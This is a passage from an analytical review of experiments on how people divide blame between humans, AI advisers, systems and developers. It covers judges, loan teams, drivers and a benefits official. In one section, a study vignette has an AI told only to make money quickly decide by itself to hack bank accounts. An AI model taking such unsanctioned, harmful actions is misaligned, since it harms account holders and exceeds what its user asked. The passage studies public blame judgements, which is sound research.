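That study, with 281 people, compared judgements of a selfish person of the participant's own gender with judgements of one of the other gender, and included a version in which the person decided without an AI. Delphi's approval improved the average judgement of a person of the same gender from −9.9 to −0.5, but barely changed it for a person of the other gender (−8.6 without the AI, −7.6 with it). The paper seems to have swapped the test statistics for these two comparisons, so the averages are safer to rely on. They suggest that "the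 AI said it was fine" works best on observers who already feel some kinship with the person, so it may do little for an official under attack from strangers.

### More responsibility beside an AI than beside a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that people hold a human more responsible when the human works with an AI, rather than accepting the AI as an excuse. In four studies, none of them preregistered, 1,801 participants read about a human who processed bank loans with a partner, either a colleague or an AI system. An investigation then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the human and the partner, where 100 meant that the human was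 fully responsible.

In every study, participants assigned the human a larger share of the blame when the human worked with an AI than with a colleague. The difference ranged from 7 points in the first study to about 14 in the second, where participants judged an employee they didn't know. The result was nearly the same whether the team had falsified clients' finances or mixed up file numbers.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each member seems to be to make its own decisions. People see an AI system as working within instructions and limits that others have set. The human could have questioned or overruled it, and so seems to be the one who had a real choice. This is close to the prediction Leib and colleagues drew from attribution theory, that people would assign less of the responsibility to a machine adviser than to a human one.

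In the second study, participants also used similar sliders to divide autonomy between the team members. On average, they gave the human about 71 points when the teammate was an AI and 53 when it was a colleague. Statistically, this difference in autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which working with an AI raised the human's share of responsibility. The data gave less support to two other explanations. Working with an AI didn't make people feel that their worth was under threat. People thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague (about 3.6 against 4.8 out of 7), but that opinion didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

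The evidence that the AI's autonomy matters is only suggestive. Participants rated autonomy right after responsibility, on the same kind of slider, and may have wanted their answers to be consistent. Nobody varied how much autonomy the AI had. A stronger test would be to tell some participants that the system could approve loans by itself and others that it needed a signature, then see whether the human's share of responsibility changed.

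A bigger problem with the slider is that it makes readers divide blame between the two parties. Suppose readers judged each party separately and gave an employee 50 points of blame regardless of the partner. If they gave a colleague 41 and an AI 28, the employee's share would be 55 per cent beside the colleague and 64 per cent beside the AI, a rise of 9 percentage points without anyone blaming the employee more. These invented figures almost exactly reproduce the pattern that Nyilasy and colleagues found in their fourth study.

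The Jena experiment suggests that something like this may have happened. When deciders rated responsibility on separate sliders, they held a computer less responsible than a human partner, but held themselves no more responsible. So the loan studies show that people assign less responsibility to an AI than to a colleague, but it is still unclear whether they also think worse of the human.

### Whether the two findings conflict

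People go easier on themselves when an AI is involved, according to Dong and Bocian, and give the human more responsibility when the partner is an AI, according to Nyilasy and colleagues. These sound contradictory, but they are different comparisons. One sets oneself against another person. The other sets an AI against a human partner. The fourth loan study, with 601 people, made both comparisons at once by having some participants imagine themselves in the team and others read about an employee named Jo:

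| Human's share of responsibility | AI partner | Human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |
| Jo | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |
| Difference | 8.46 | 9.78 | |

In this table, the human's share of responsibility was 9 or 10 points higher with an AI than with a colleague, whether people were judging themselves or Jo. With either partner, people gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave Jo.

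The table does cast doubt on part of Dong and Bocian's explanation. They argue that an AI gives people room to excuse themselves. If it gave them more room than a colleague does, the gap between how they judged themselves and Jo should have been wider with an AI partner, but it was slightly narrower. The study can't rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true gap could be up to 6 points wider with an AI and still have produced these results by chance. But the simplest reading is that people favour themselves about equally whoever their partner is.

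The Delphi study is consistent with this reading because it had no human adviser. A friend who approved of keeping the eight dollars might have eased people's consciences just as well. The study also differs from the loan studies in that Delphi explicitly approved of the selfish choice or objected to it, whereas the bank's AI only worked on the same loans. Perhaps people excuse themselves by pointing to what an adviser said, which is harder to do with a partner that said nothing in particular.

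Participants in both sets of studies only imagined the situation, and it's easy to accept blame for a discrimination scandal that never happened. People who face real dismissal might give themselves much less than 55 points. The loan studies had no version in which the employee worked alone, so their results don't cover an official who had no adviser before the AI system.

The fourth loan study suggests that the benefits official would assign herself a larger share of the blame if she had software in place of a caseworker, and that other people would raise her share by about the same amount. If she used her own judgment to predict theirs, she would also underestimate the share they assign her by about 8 points. The results from Tel Aviv suggest that she would underestimate it further if the software became very good, because her sense of her own part would shrink faster than other people's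 sense of it.

These findings compare group averages from different people in the two roles, so they don't show whether officials who feel unusually guilty are also the ones others blame unusually harshly. Douer and Meyer paired each actor with an observer, which could have helped answer this, but the published analysis compares only the averages of the two roles. Participants in these experiments also didn't guess how others would judge them. An official who knows that people tend to flatter themselves could correct for that when guessing.

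## How citizens blame public decision-makers who relied on AI

Premise 2 is that observers blame people less for a harm if AI advice led to it. Experiments about government decisions have had mixed results. Americans blamed a judge at least as much for following an algorithm as for deciding alone, while Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for errors that involved AI. Dutch citizens held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by people. The experiments don't establish why the results differ, and several obvious explanations don't fit the results well.

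### A judge and a repeat drunk driver

Legal scholars have worried that risk scores will protect judges from criticism. A judge who releases a defendant with a low score can point to the score if the defendant then commits a crime, while a judge who ignored a high score has to explain why. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested both parts of this worry on the American public.

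Participants read about a judge who has to choose between prison and probation for a repeat drunk driver. In all seven versions of the story, the judge chooses probation, and the driver later kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge has no adviser in one version, and in the other six gets advice from a computer algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The judge follows advice to choose probation in three of these six versions and rejects advice to choose prison in the other three.

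Ozer and colleagues used three samples, each meant to match the make-up of the US population:

| Sample | Date | People analysed | Versions of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Lucid online panel | June 2021 | 923 | 7 |
| Study 1, AmeriSpeak panel | 2021 | 1,842 | 7 |
| Study 2, Lucid online panel | March 2022 | 1,423 | 3 |

The researchers registered their predictions for Study 1 on 22 June 2021, after they had collected the first sample but, they report, before they had looked at it. The two Lucid samples include only people who passed attention checks, about 62 per cent of participants in 2021 and 40 per cent in 2022, so they may represent careful readers better than they represent the general public.

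Participants rated how much blame each party in the story deserved, using a separate scale from 1 to 10 for each. Ozer and colleagues predicted that following either the algorithm or a probation officer would lower the judge's blame by about the same amount, and that following both would lower it most. They also expected a judge who overruled the algorithm to get more blame.

In Study 1, participants blamed the judge more when the judge had received advice, whether or not the judge followed it. Following the algorithm raised blame by 9 per cent of the scale (roughly 0.8 points on the original ratings), and overruling it raised blame by about 6 per cent (roughly 0.5 points). Blame rose least, by 5.3 per cent, when the judge followed both the algorithm and the probation officer. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less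 as a result.

These effects are small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations. They did not extend to whether participants would vote for the judge, although losing votes might be the sanction an elected judge fears most.

The comparison between the algorithm and the probation officer is more relevant to an official whose caseworkers used to advise her. Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between the two. Among the six versions with advice, blame rose most when the judge followed the algorithm, so nothing in the data suggests that an algorithm protects a judge better than a human adviser would. A small advantage is still possible, because with roughly 350 to 400 people per version, chance could hide a true difference of about 5 per cent of the scale.

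Ozer and colleagues warn that effects this small often fail to replicate, and theirs did not clearly replicate in Study 2. That study had only three versions: the judge had no adviser, followed an algorithm or overruled one. Blame was again slightly higher in both versions with the algorithm than in the one without, but neither difference was statistically significant. A further analysis in the paper implies that following the algorithm raised blame by about 2.6 per cent of the scale. If each version had about 470 readers and their answers varied as much as in Study 1, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 per cent to a rise of about 7 per cent.

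That range is hard to reconcile with premise 2, at least for this judge and compared with deciding alone. It does not firmly support the opposite claim either. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, a 2026 review, cites the paper and one other for the claim that citizens "tend to place extra blame on judges who use AI advice". Study 1 found this extra blame, but Study 2 did not confirm it.

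The story may also have affected the results. The versions with advice differed in wording from the version without it, and Ozer and colleagues caution that answers could be very sensitive to how a story presents the advice. In their story, "computer scientists and criminal justice experts" developed the algorithm, and readers might have reacted differently to a commercial product with a history of errors. The story also covers only one kind of mistake, releasing someone who turns out to be dangerous. They couldn't write the opposite mistake in the same way, because nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended.

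### Following advice as a failure to judge

Study 2 also examined why following an algorithm might not protect a judge from blame. One possible reason was that people expect more of a judge who has a sophisticated tool, and so are less willing to excuse a mistake. Participants who thought the judge should have made the correct decision did assign more blame. But following the algorithm didn't significantly raise that expectation, so higher expectations can't explain much.

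There was more support for a second idea, that people see a judge who follows advice as giving up the duty to decide. Ozer and colleagues asked participants how much the decision reflected the judge's own evaluation rather than the adviser's, and how much it should have. When the judge had followed the algorithm, participants were more inclined to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgement. Those who said so also blamed the judge more. In their comments, participants often stressed the judge's duty to decide, with remarks such as "they hold the office".

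The remark fits the distinction Albrecht and colleagues draw between responsibility for doing the work and responsibility that comes with an office. An algorithm can take over some of the judge's work, but the judge still holds the office. A newspaper reader might think the same of the benefits official. If her job is to check the list and she says "the system drew it up", she explains where the errors came from but also effectively admits that she didn't check it.

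The evidence for this explanation is thinner than it first appears. Ozer and colleagues report that it accounts for about 66 per cent of the effect of following the algorithm. They arrived at this figure by multiplying two estimates: how much following the algorithm changed participants' opinion that the judge should have relied more on their own judgement, and how strongly that opinion went along with blame. The product was 0.017, or 1.7 per cent of the scale. The whole effect was therefore

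0.017 / 0.66 ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 per cent of the scale. So the explanation covers two thirds of an effect that Study 2 couldn't distinguish from zero.

The second estimate is also open to doubt. The researchers randomly assigned the version each participant read, but not what participants thought of the judge afterwards. Participants who were angry about the pedestrian's death may have blamed the judge first and then decided that the judge should have thought harder. The question was also awkward for people whose judge had no adviser to rely on. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that such analyses are vulnerable to these problems and that their own result isn't especially robust.

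If the explanation is right, officials might reduce their blame by showing that they used their own judgement. The benefits official could keep notes on the files she opened and the names she questioned. Ozer and colleagues similarly recommend that judges be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them. But they didn't include such an explanation in any version of the story, so we don't know whether it would reduce blame.

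### Readers who trust experts

Ozer and colleagues also suspected that trust in experts would affect people's reactions, so they asked participants in Study 2 how much they trusted seven kinds of experts. When the judge decided alone, trust made almost no difference to how much participants blamed the judge. When the judge overruled the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33 per cent more blame than those who trusted them least. Only the most trusting participants, a minority of the sample, blamed the judge more for overruling the algorithm than for deciding alone.

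People who trust experts seem to regard overruling an algorithm as reckless, while people who distrust experts seem to find it reasonable. A judge who overrules an algorithm may therefore get very different reactions from different audiences, even if the average reaction is about the same as it is to a judge who had no advice.

The reaction to a judge who followed the algorithm matters more for premise 2. The most trusting participants assigned this judge about 17 per cent less blame than the least trusting did, but the relationship between trust and blame was not statistically significant. In Study 1, participants with more trust in algorithms specifically also blamed the judge somewhat less for following one, though this result just missed significance. Premise 2 may be true only of observers who trust algorithms. Trust was not randomly assigned, however, so some other difference between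 trusting and distrustful people could explain these results.

In Study 1, age, gender, race and education did not change how people reacted to the advice, but politics did to some extent. Participants who identified more strongly with the Republican Party placed more of the blame on a judge who had followed or overruled the algorithm.

### Two studies that found less blame

*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports a vignette experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens. Participants blamed government authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision than when people had made it alone. Only the result for assisted decisions is relevant to AI advice.

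However, Tao and colleagues measured blame of the authorities rather than of individual officials. A citizen could blame a benefits agency less because it used AI and still blame the official who signed the list just as much. If the agency's leaders decide which systems to buy, less blame for the agency might make them keener on AI without making any individual official feel safer.

Participants blamed the authorities more when they learned how deserving the victims were. In the benefits case, a newspaper profile of one of the 30 claimants that described the hospital letter and the unpaid rent might have this effect. An official who hopes that the AI will limit the blame can't control whether such a profile appears.

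Liu and Li found a much larger reduction, and they measured the responsibility assigned to an individual. Each of their 300 participants read one of three versions of a legal decision that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first version, a human reviewer wrote the recommendation. In the second, the AI wrote it and gave its reasons, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation. In the third, the reviewer did little more than check the AI's work for procedural errors.

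| The AI's role | Reviewer's responsibility (1–7) | Reviewer's control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | 5.56 | 5.07 |
| Recommended a decision | 4.44 | 3.94 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.87 | 3.32 |

The second version is a clear case of AI advice, since the reviewer was free to reject the recommendation. Participants still rated the reviewer 1.12 points less responsible than in the first version, which is about two thirds of the total drop between the first and third. This drop is about 19 per cent of the scale, whereas the American Study 1 found a 9 per cent rise. Participants rated the reviewer and the AI separately, so the drop can't be explained by their having to divide responsibility between the two on a single scale.

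The main difficulty is identifying what caused the drop in responsibility, because several things changed at once between versions. In the second version, for example, the reviewer no longer wrote the recommendation. Readers might have held the reviewer less responsible by the same amount if a law clerk had written it, but Liu and Li had no version with a clerk. Their responsibility score also covers more than blame.

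Liu and Li also leave out many details of how the study was run. They document no preregistration and don't report the dates, the survey platform, the language of the questionnaire or whether participants were paid. The paper doesn't name the city where participants lived, though both authors work in China. Participants were all between 18 and 35, most had a university education, and the study didn't require legal expertise.

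Of the 318 people first recorded, 18 are missing from the analysis, and the records don't show why or whether they had already read a version of the story. Their absence can't account for the drop. Even if all 18 had read the first version and given the reviewer the lowest possible score, the average for that version would have been about 4.9, still higher than the 4.4 for the second. The lack of a preregistered plan is also less of a worry than it would be for a marginal result, because choosing among reasonable analyses is unlikely to produce a difference this large. The missing records make it harder to know which population the result applies to, and nobody could repeat the study exactly.

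### Public bodies and discriminatory algorithms

Some of the most notorious failures of government algorithms involve discrimination, which people may judge differently from an ordinary mistake. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by people.

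Experiments about private employers found the opposite. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated and less likely to hold the organisation responsible, mainly because they didn't think an algorithm was motivated by prejudice. Perhaps people expect a public body to treat citizens equally whatever its motives, but judge a company more by whether somebody there is sexist. This is only a guess, because the two papers also differ in country and kind of decision.

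Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that participants held an organisation less responsible for an algorithm developed externally than for one it had developed itself. This fits attribution theory, which emphasises control, because an agency has more control over a system it builds. An agency could therefore protect itself somewhat by buying its software, although it still chooses the supplier and decides whether to use the product.

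Research on ordinary contracting suggests the same. *A cross cultural replication of citizens blame of politicians* (2025), with 3,600 participants, found that politicians received less blame for a failing service if they had contracted it out to a private company. The original study, in England, did not find this effect. So some of the protection an agency gets from external software may come from the involvement of an outside company rather than from AI.

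These results concern organisations, and it isn't obvious how they apply to the benefits official. She didn't build the system in either case, so she might not care where it came from. But if readers stop blaming the agency because an outside company made the software, she may be the only public servant left for them to blame.

In 2020, after British authorities cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to help set A-level grades, and many students got lower grades than their teachers had expected. *The algorithm will screw you* analysed how people assigned blame on Twitter, where nobody had given them a list of people and organisations to rate. They blamed Ofqual and the government, but most often wrote about the algorithm as though it had acted by itself, perhaps partly because no official had personally lowered a student's grade. The tweets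 can't show whether Ofqual would have received more blame if its staff had set the same grades by hand.

### Why the results might differ

The four main experiments differ in several respects at once:

| Who is judged | What the AI did | Compared with | Country | Blame or responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge | Recommended probation or prison | No adviser, or a probation officer | United States | Slightly higher or unchanged |
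| Government authorities | Made or assisted the decision | Human decision-makers | China | Lower |
| A legal reviewer | Recommended a decision or did most of the analysis | AI that only organised documents | Probably China | Lower |
| Public organisations | Discriminated | Human discrimination | Netherlands | No lower |

Researchers have tested a few explanations within individual studies. Ozer and colleagues found no clear difference between human and machine advisers, and little support for the idea that advice raises expectations. Alon-Barkat and colleagues varied who had developed the algorithm, and Tao and colleagues varied what participants knew about the victims. But these experiments didn't test the same story in several countries or compare an official with an organisation in otherwise identical cases, so any explanation of the conflict between the studies is conjecture.

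Some possible explanations don't fit the table. Whether the decision-maker was an individual or an organisation doesn't explain the differences, because one individual (the legal reviewer) received less blame and the other (the judge) didn't, and the organisations are split in the same way. The amount of work the AI did doesn't explain them either. The judge and the reviewer in Liu and Li's second version had both received a recommendation they were free to reject, and readers reacted to them very differently. Nor does the wording of the questions explain the conflict, since Ozer et al. and Tao et al. both asked about blame and got different answers.

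The results do fit a difference between countries. Both studies that found a reduction seem to be Chinese, and the two that didn't are from the United States and the Netherlands. With only four studies, this is weak evidence. Even if country made no difference, the two reductions would both fall in the Chinese studies by chance one time in six.

Some evidence also counts against the cultural explanation. *A cross cultural replication of citizens blame of politicians* found that delegating work typically shifted less blame in East Asia. If the same were true of delegating to AI, the Chinese studies should have found the smaller reductions in blame. People might make an exception for AI because they trust it, but Liu and Li's participants rated their trust at only 3.2 to 3.7 out of 7 on average across the three versions, although they gave these ratings after learning that the decision had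 gone wrong.

The date of the studies may also matter. Ozer and colleagues collected their answers in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was available. Americans who now use AI advice might be more forgiving of a judge who relied on it, or less forgiving because they have seen how often it is wrong.

The type of mistake could also matter. The judge was too lenient and a stranger died, whereas the legal reviewer's mistake harmed the person whose case it was. Ozer and colleagues cite evidence that the public judges wrongful release and wrongful imprisonment differently. The benefits official resembles the reviewer in that her errors harm the claimants themselves, so she may have more to gain from AI advice than the American results suggest. But neither the judge nor the reviewer set out to harm anyone, so the results provide little evidence about an official who signs a list knowing that it is unlawful.

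Leaving more of the judgement to AI seems to have excused the official in Liu and Li's study but counted against the official in the American study. Liu and Li asked whether the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own, and agreement fell from 5.66 to 4.70 to 3.88 as the AI did more. Participants who agreed less also held the reviewer less responsible. In the American study, participants who thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgement blamed the judge more.

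Which of the two it is may depend on what readers think the official's job was. The American judge had full authority over the sentence with or without an algorithm, so relying on one looked like neglecting a duty. In Liu and Li's third version, the procedure left the reviewer little to do but check for obvious errors, so it would be odd to accuse the reviewer of neglecting a job that belonged to the AI. Their second version is harder to explain this way, because the reviewer could still inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation. Readers may have thought that writing the recommendation was now the AI's job and that the reviewer was only there to catch its mistakes.

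An experiment could test this explanation with the benefits official. Half the readers would learn that her agency requires her to open every file before she signs, and the other half that it only requires her to check that the list is complete. Within each half, some readers would be told that the list came from an AI system and others that it came from a caseworker. If the explanation is right, readers should blame her much more if her agency required her to open the files, and replacing the caseworker with an AI system should make little difference. Running the same experiment in China and the United States would show whether blame differs by country when the official's duties are the same.

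## How blame is divided between the person, the adviser, the system and its makers

When people blame a machine for a harm, they may blame its user less or just as much. American participants in Ozer and colleagues' study blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less, while participants in Liu and Li's study held the legal reviewer less responsible as the AI did more. Experiments involving drivers, companies and hospitals suggest that both effects can occur at once, with some of the machine's blame shifted from the person and some added to the total. A machine's involvement does very little to reduce the blame on a person who meant to do harm.

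### A driver with a warning system

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to read about a driver who reaches a junction in bad visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The versions differed in whether the assistant was switched on and whether the driver crashed. Participants rated the driver and the assistant on separate sliders from −100 to 100.

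Switching the assistant on changed the average responsibility ratings as follows:

| | Driver | AI assistant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | −28 | +47 | +19 |
| No crash | −43 | +137 | +94 |

After a crash, the assistant received 47 points of responsibility. If a point for the driver is worth the same as a point for the assistant, 28 of those points were taken from the driver and 19 were added to the total. Ratings of blame and causal influence followed the same pattern. The driver was still rated 68 points more responsible for the crash than the assistant.

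People gave the assistant much more credit than blame, rating it 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash, while the driver's rating differed by only 3 points. Longin and colleagues point out that people also see human advisers as more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, so the difference may have little to do with AI. A benefits official could find that the system gets much of the credit when a list is correct, but that she keeps most of the responsibility when it is faulty.

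It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants described it as a tool but still held it responsible, which people don't usually do with tools. To test whether the word "AI" was the reason, Longin and colleagues gave 194 other people the crash story with a warning device that used no AI. They didn't rate that device as more responsible when it was switched on, and if anything its rating fell by 14 points.

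Longin and colleagues conclude that drivers share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary device. Their data support the claim about the machines better than the claim about the driver. With the ordinary device on, the driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points. They report this fall as not significant, but their confidence interval runs from about 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero. The fall with the AI assistant was 11 points larger, but a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the margin of error on that difference at about 15 points, so the AI may not have lowered the driver's rating any more than the ordinary device did.

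The result for the ordinary device also complicates the idea that blame moves from one party to another. Readers held the driver less responsible, although they assigned no responsibility to the device. Perhaps they assumed that someone driving with a working warning system was taking more care.

### A human-like AI and two kinds of scale

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked whether people who see a human-like mind in an AI blame it more and the humans around it less. She measured blame on both a shared scale and separate ones, which makes the paper a good test of how much that choice matters.

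In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average they assigned 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI. They also rated how much of a mind they thought the AI had on a seven-point scale. Each extra point went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

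In the second study, Joo varied the AI's apparent mind. One group read about a plain AI program, and another about an AI described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. This time the 163 participants rated each party's fault on its own scale from 1 to 7. The last two columns below convert the average ratings into shares of the total, counting "not at all" as zero:

| | Plain AI | Human-like AI | Share, plain AI | Share, human-like AI |
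|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 27.2% | 25.7% |

When the AI seemed human, the blame rating of every human party rose slightly, but their shares of the total blame fell. Only the increase in the AI's own rating was statistically significant. The published confidence interval for the change in the company's rating runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so if a human-like AI reduced the company's blame rating at all, the reduction was probably very small.

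In Joo's third study, participants again divided 100 per cent of the blame, this time for an AI showing violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was "Tony", who likes playing the guitar, its share rose from 6 to 10 per cent and the company's fell again, from 29 to 23. With only 101 participants, this is weak evidence. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count a difference in only one direction, and got a p-value of 0.045 for the company. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.09. She also hadn't predicted which of the four human parties would be blamed less, so she had four chances to find a fall.

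Joo suggests that people who rated each party separately may have found it harder to tell the parties' roles apart. A simpler explanation is that the shares of blame had to add up to 100 per cent. That explains the direction of her results but not their size. Converting the separate ratings to percentage shares lowers the company's share by less than 1 point, while the third study found a fall of 6 points. The difference could be due to chance or to the change of story.

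Nobody in these stories took advice, so they are only indirect evidence about the benefits official. If her agency gave the software a name and a friendly manner, readers might blame the software a little more, but Joo's separate ratings don't suggest they would blame the humans any less.

### Broken norms

*Blaming Humans and Machines* also used separate scales, from 0 (no blame) to 6 (extreme blame). In its first study, 209 Americans read that a software firm's AI system had rejected a job applicant, Taylor. Depending on the version, Taylor got no explanation, read that she lacked experience, or read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman.

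| Explanation | AI system | Developer | Firm using the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| Lack of experience | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| Being a woman | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |

When a system's hiring was openly sexist, people blamed the developer and the firm much more, but their blame of the system did not clearly change. Participants seem to have treated the discrimination as something the humans had built or tolerated.

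Two further studies, with 406 and 538 people, moved the story to a hospital where an AI system decides which emergency patients can wait. In some versions the patient waited eight hours and then got medicine, and in others the patient died. Participants blamed the hospital, the developer and the system more when the patient died. In the larger study, average blame rose from 4.35 to 5.17 for the hospital, from 4.02 to 4.47 for the developer, and from 2.74 to 3.54 for the system. Since total blame increased with the worse harm, participants were not dividing a fixed amount among the three.

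Participants whose written reasons pointed to the machine's own part in the decision blamed it 1.8 points more than those whose reasons didn't. They also blamed the developer 0.3 points more, and the hospital or firm about the same amount. This counts against the worry that people use the machine as a scapegoat. However, some people may blame everyone more, which could hide a real shift in blame from humans to the machine. In these stories, the system also made the decision by itself, without any official's approval, and the "user" was an organisation.

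*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 628 participants read about a human and a machine that acted independently of each other and both contributed to a harm on the road, in medicine or in the military. Participants assigned more blame to whichever party had broken a norm, and this was equally true of humans and machines. In the third study, blame also shifted between the two, so that more blame for one meant less for the other.

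Breaking a norm mattered for Meier and colleagues' machines but not for the hiring system. The most likely reason is that the machines acted on their own, so readers could attribute a violation to the machine itself. The hiring system belonged to a firm that had chosen to use it, so readers who disliked the system's reasons could blame the developer and the employer for them.

Whether the parties act independently may also explain why blame moved between them in one case and grew for all of them in the other. If a careful driver and a reckless robot car collide, the robot's recklessness explains the crash, and the driver had no duty to prevent it. But the benefits official's job includes checking her software, so any error it makes is also one she failed to catch, and readers could easily blame both.

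### When a person sets the goal and an AI chooses the crime

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied harms that an AI causes while acting for someone. Their British and American participants read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame and Brown's on separate scales from 0 to 100, and the first 50 participants gave the AI 78 and Brown 45.

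In the next study, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided. When Brown told it to hack the bank, he got 87 points of blame and the AI got 47. When he asked only for money, he got 50 and the AI got 74. In a third version, Brown mentioned that he needed funds for a political campaign, and the AI set itself the goal of getting rich. The blame for each was no different from the second version, so Brown's blame depended on whether he had chosen the crime.

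Later participants also rated the AI's developer, or rated two parts of the AI separately: the language model that planned the hack and the software tool that carried it out. Brown's average blame changed like this:

| Parties rated besides Brown | Brown ordered the hack | Brown asked only for money |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 87 | 50 |
| AI system and developer | 88 | 36 |
| Language model and software tool | 93 | 28 |

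When Brown had asked only for money, his rating fell even though participants rated each party on its own scale. The total for all parties rose from about 123 points to 187 with the developer and 177 with the divided AI. People may therefore judge someone more leniently when they can see more parties to blame, even if they rate each party separately.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence lowers blame of the user, Brown, but not of the AI. Their evidence for this contrast is weak. The AI's blame also fell, from 74 to 68, and their test found no significant difference between this fall and Brown's. Dividing the AI into two parts, without adding a human, lowered Brown's blame even more. The comparisons are also between separately recruited groups, whose average age was 38 in the earlier study and about 46 in the later ones. On the other hand, the story with the developer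 added that Brown had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, and people still blamed him less, even though this should have made him look worse.

When Brown had ordered the hack, the involvement of other parties did not reduce the blame he received. Readers blamed a developer who had released the system despite knowing what it could do (78 points), but they did not blame Brown any less as a result. This fits Malle and colleagues' account, in which people consider whether harm could have been prevented only when it was unintentional.

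These stories differ a lot from cases where someone follows advice. Brown never sees the plan, so he cannot reject it, whereas the benefits official sees the list before any payment stops. Brown is more like an agency head who tells a contractor to reduce fraud and later learns that its software has stopped payments to honest claimants.

Carro and Lagnado came closer to advice when they swapped the roles. In this study, with 160 people, an AI system gave the instructions and Brown hacked the bank himself:

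| What the AI told Brown to do | Blame of Brown | Blame of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money quickly | 94 | 26 |
| Make money by breaking into bank accounts | 87 | 57 |

When the AI named the crime, its blame rose by 31 points and Brown's fell by 7, so most of the AI's extra blame added to the total. People blamed Brown as much for hacking the bank on the AI's instruction as for ordering the AI to hack it.

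This is one of the few results about a person who knowingly does harm on a machine's suggestion, the case that matters most for refusal. It suggests that "the AI told me to" is a poor excuse. But the experiment had no version in which Brown acted without an AI or on a person's instruction, so it doesn't show how much an AI reduces blame compared with either. Everyone also recognises bank robbery as a crime. An unlawful list of benefit cuts on official paper may look more like ordinary work, and an official who acts on it can add that acting on such lists was her job.

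### A power to intervene that nobody can use

Many rules for AI systems require that a human be able to overrule the machine. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame the human more for the AI's mistakes when the human has this ability, even if there is no time to use it.

In one of the experiments that Dinerstein describes in *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car in 2035 that suddenly swerves into another car and badly injures both drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the rest that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. Participants rated the owner's responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how far the owner and the manufacturer were liable.

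Participants condemned the car's owner more, and held the manufacturer less liable, when the car had a manual mode. In both versions, they held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. Arnestad and colleagues found the same pattern with a surgical robot that cuts an artery, an AI that misses a tumour on an X-ray and a program that loses a widow's savings. The manual mode therefore moved some of the blame from the maker to the person, whereas premise 2 predicts the opposite when a person can blame a machine.

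A later experiment with 454 Americans examined why, using a scenario in which a self-driving car injured a child. The manual mode made participants more likely to think that the owner had caused the accident and could have prevented it by acting differently. Both opinions were associated with more blame. Telling participants that the AI was safer than a human driver did not remove the effect.

These results suggest that a "return" button exposes the benefits official to blame whether or not she can use it. Suppose her agency gives her 20 minutes to review 400 names. She can't find a hospital letter in the three seconds she has for each. Someone who reads about the case in the newspaper learns only that she had the power to reject the list and didn't, and may think she would have caught the error if she had looked. Her agency and the software company may get less blame than if the software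 had stopped the payments by itself.

If she reacts like the drone supervisors who had only one permitted action, she may feel that she had no control over the decision while the public holds her responsible for it.

The effect may be weaker for the official than for the car owner. The owner freely chose to let the car drive, while people whose cars had no manual mode never had that choice. Some of the owner's extra blame may be for handing over control rather than for failing to take it back. The official didn't choose the software or the deadline. If readers knew this, they might direct more of their anger at whoever chose them, and the agency's instructions to her would become important evidence.

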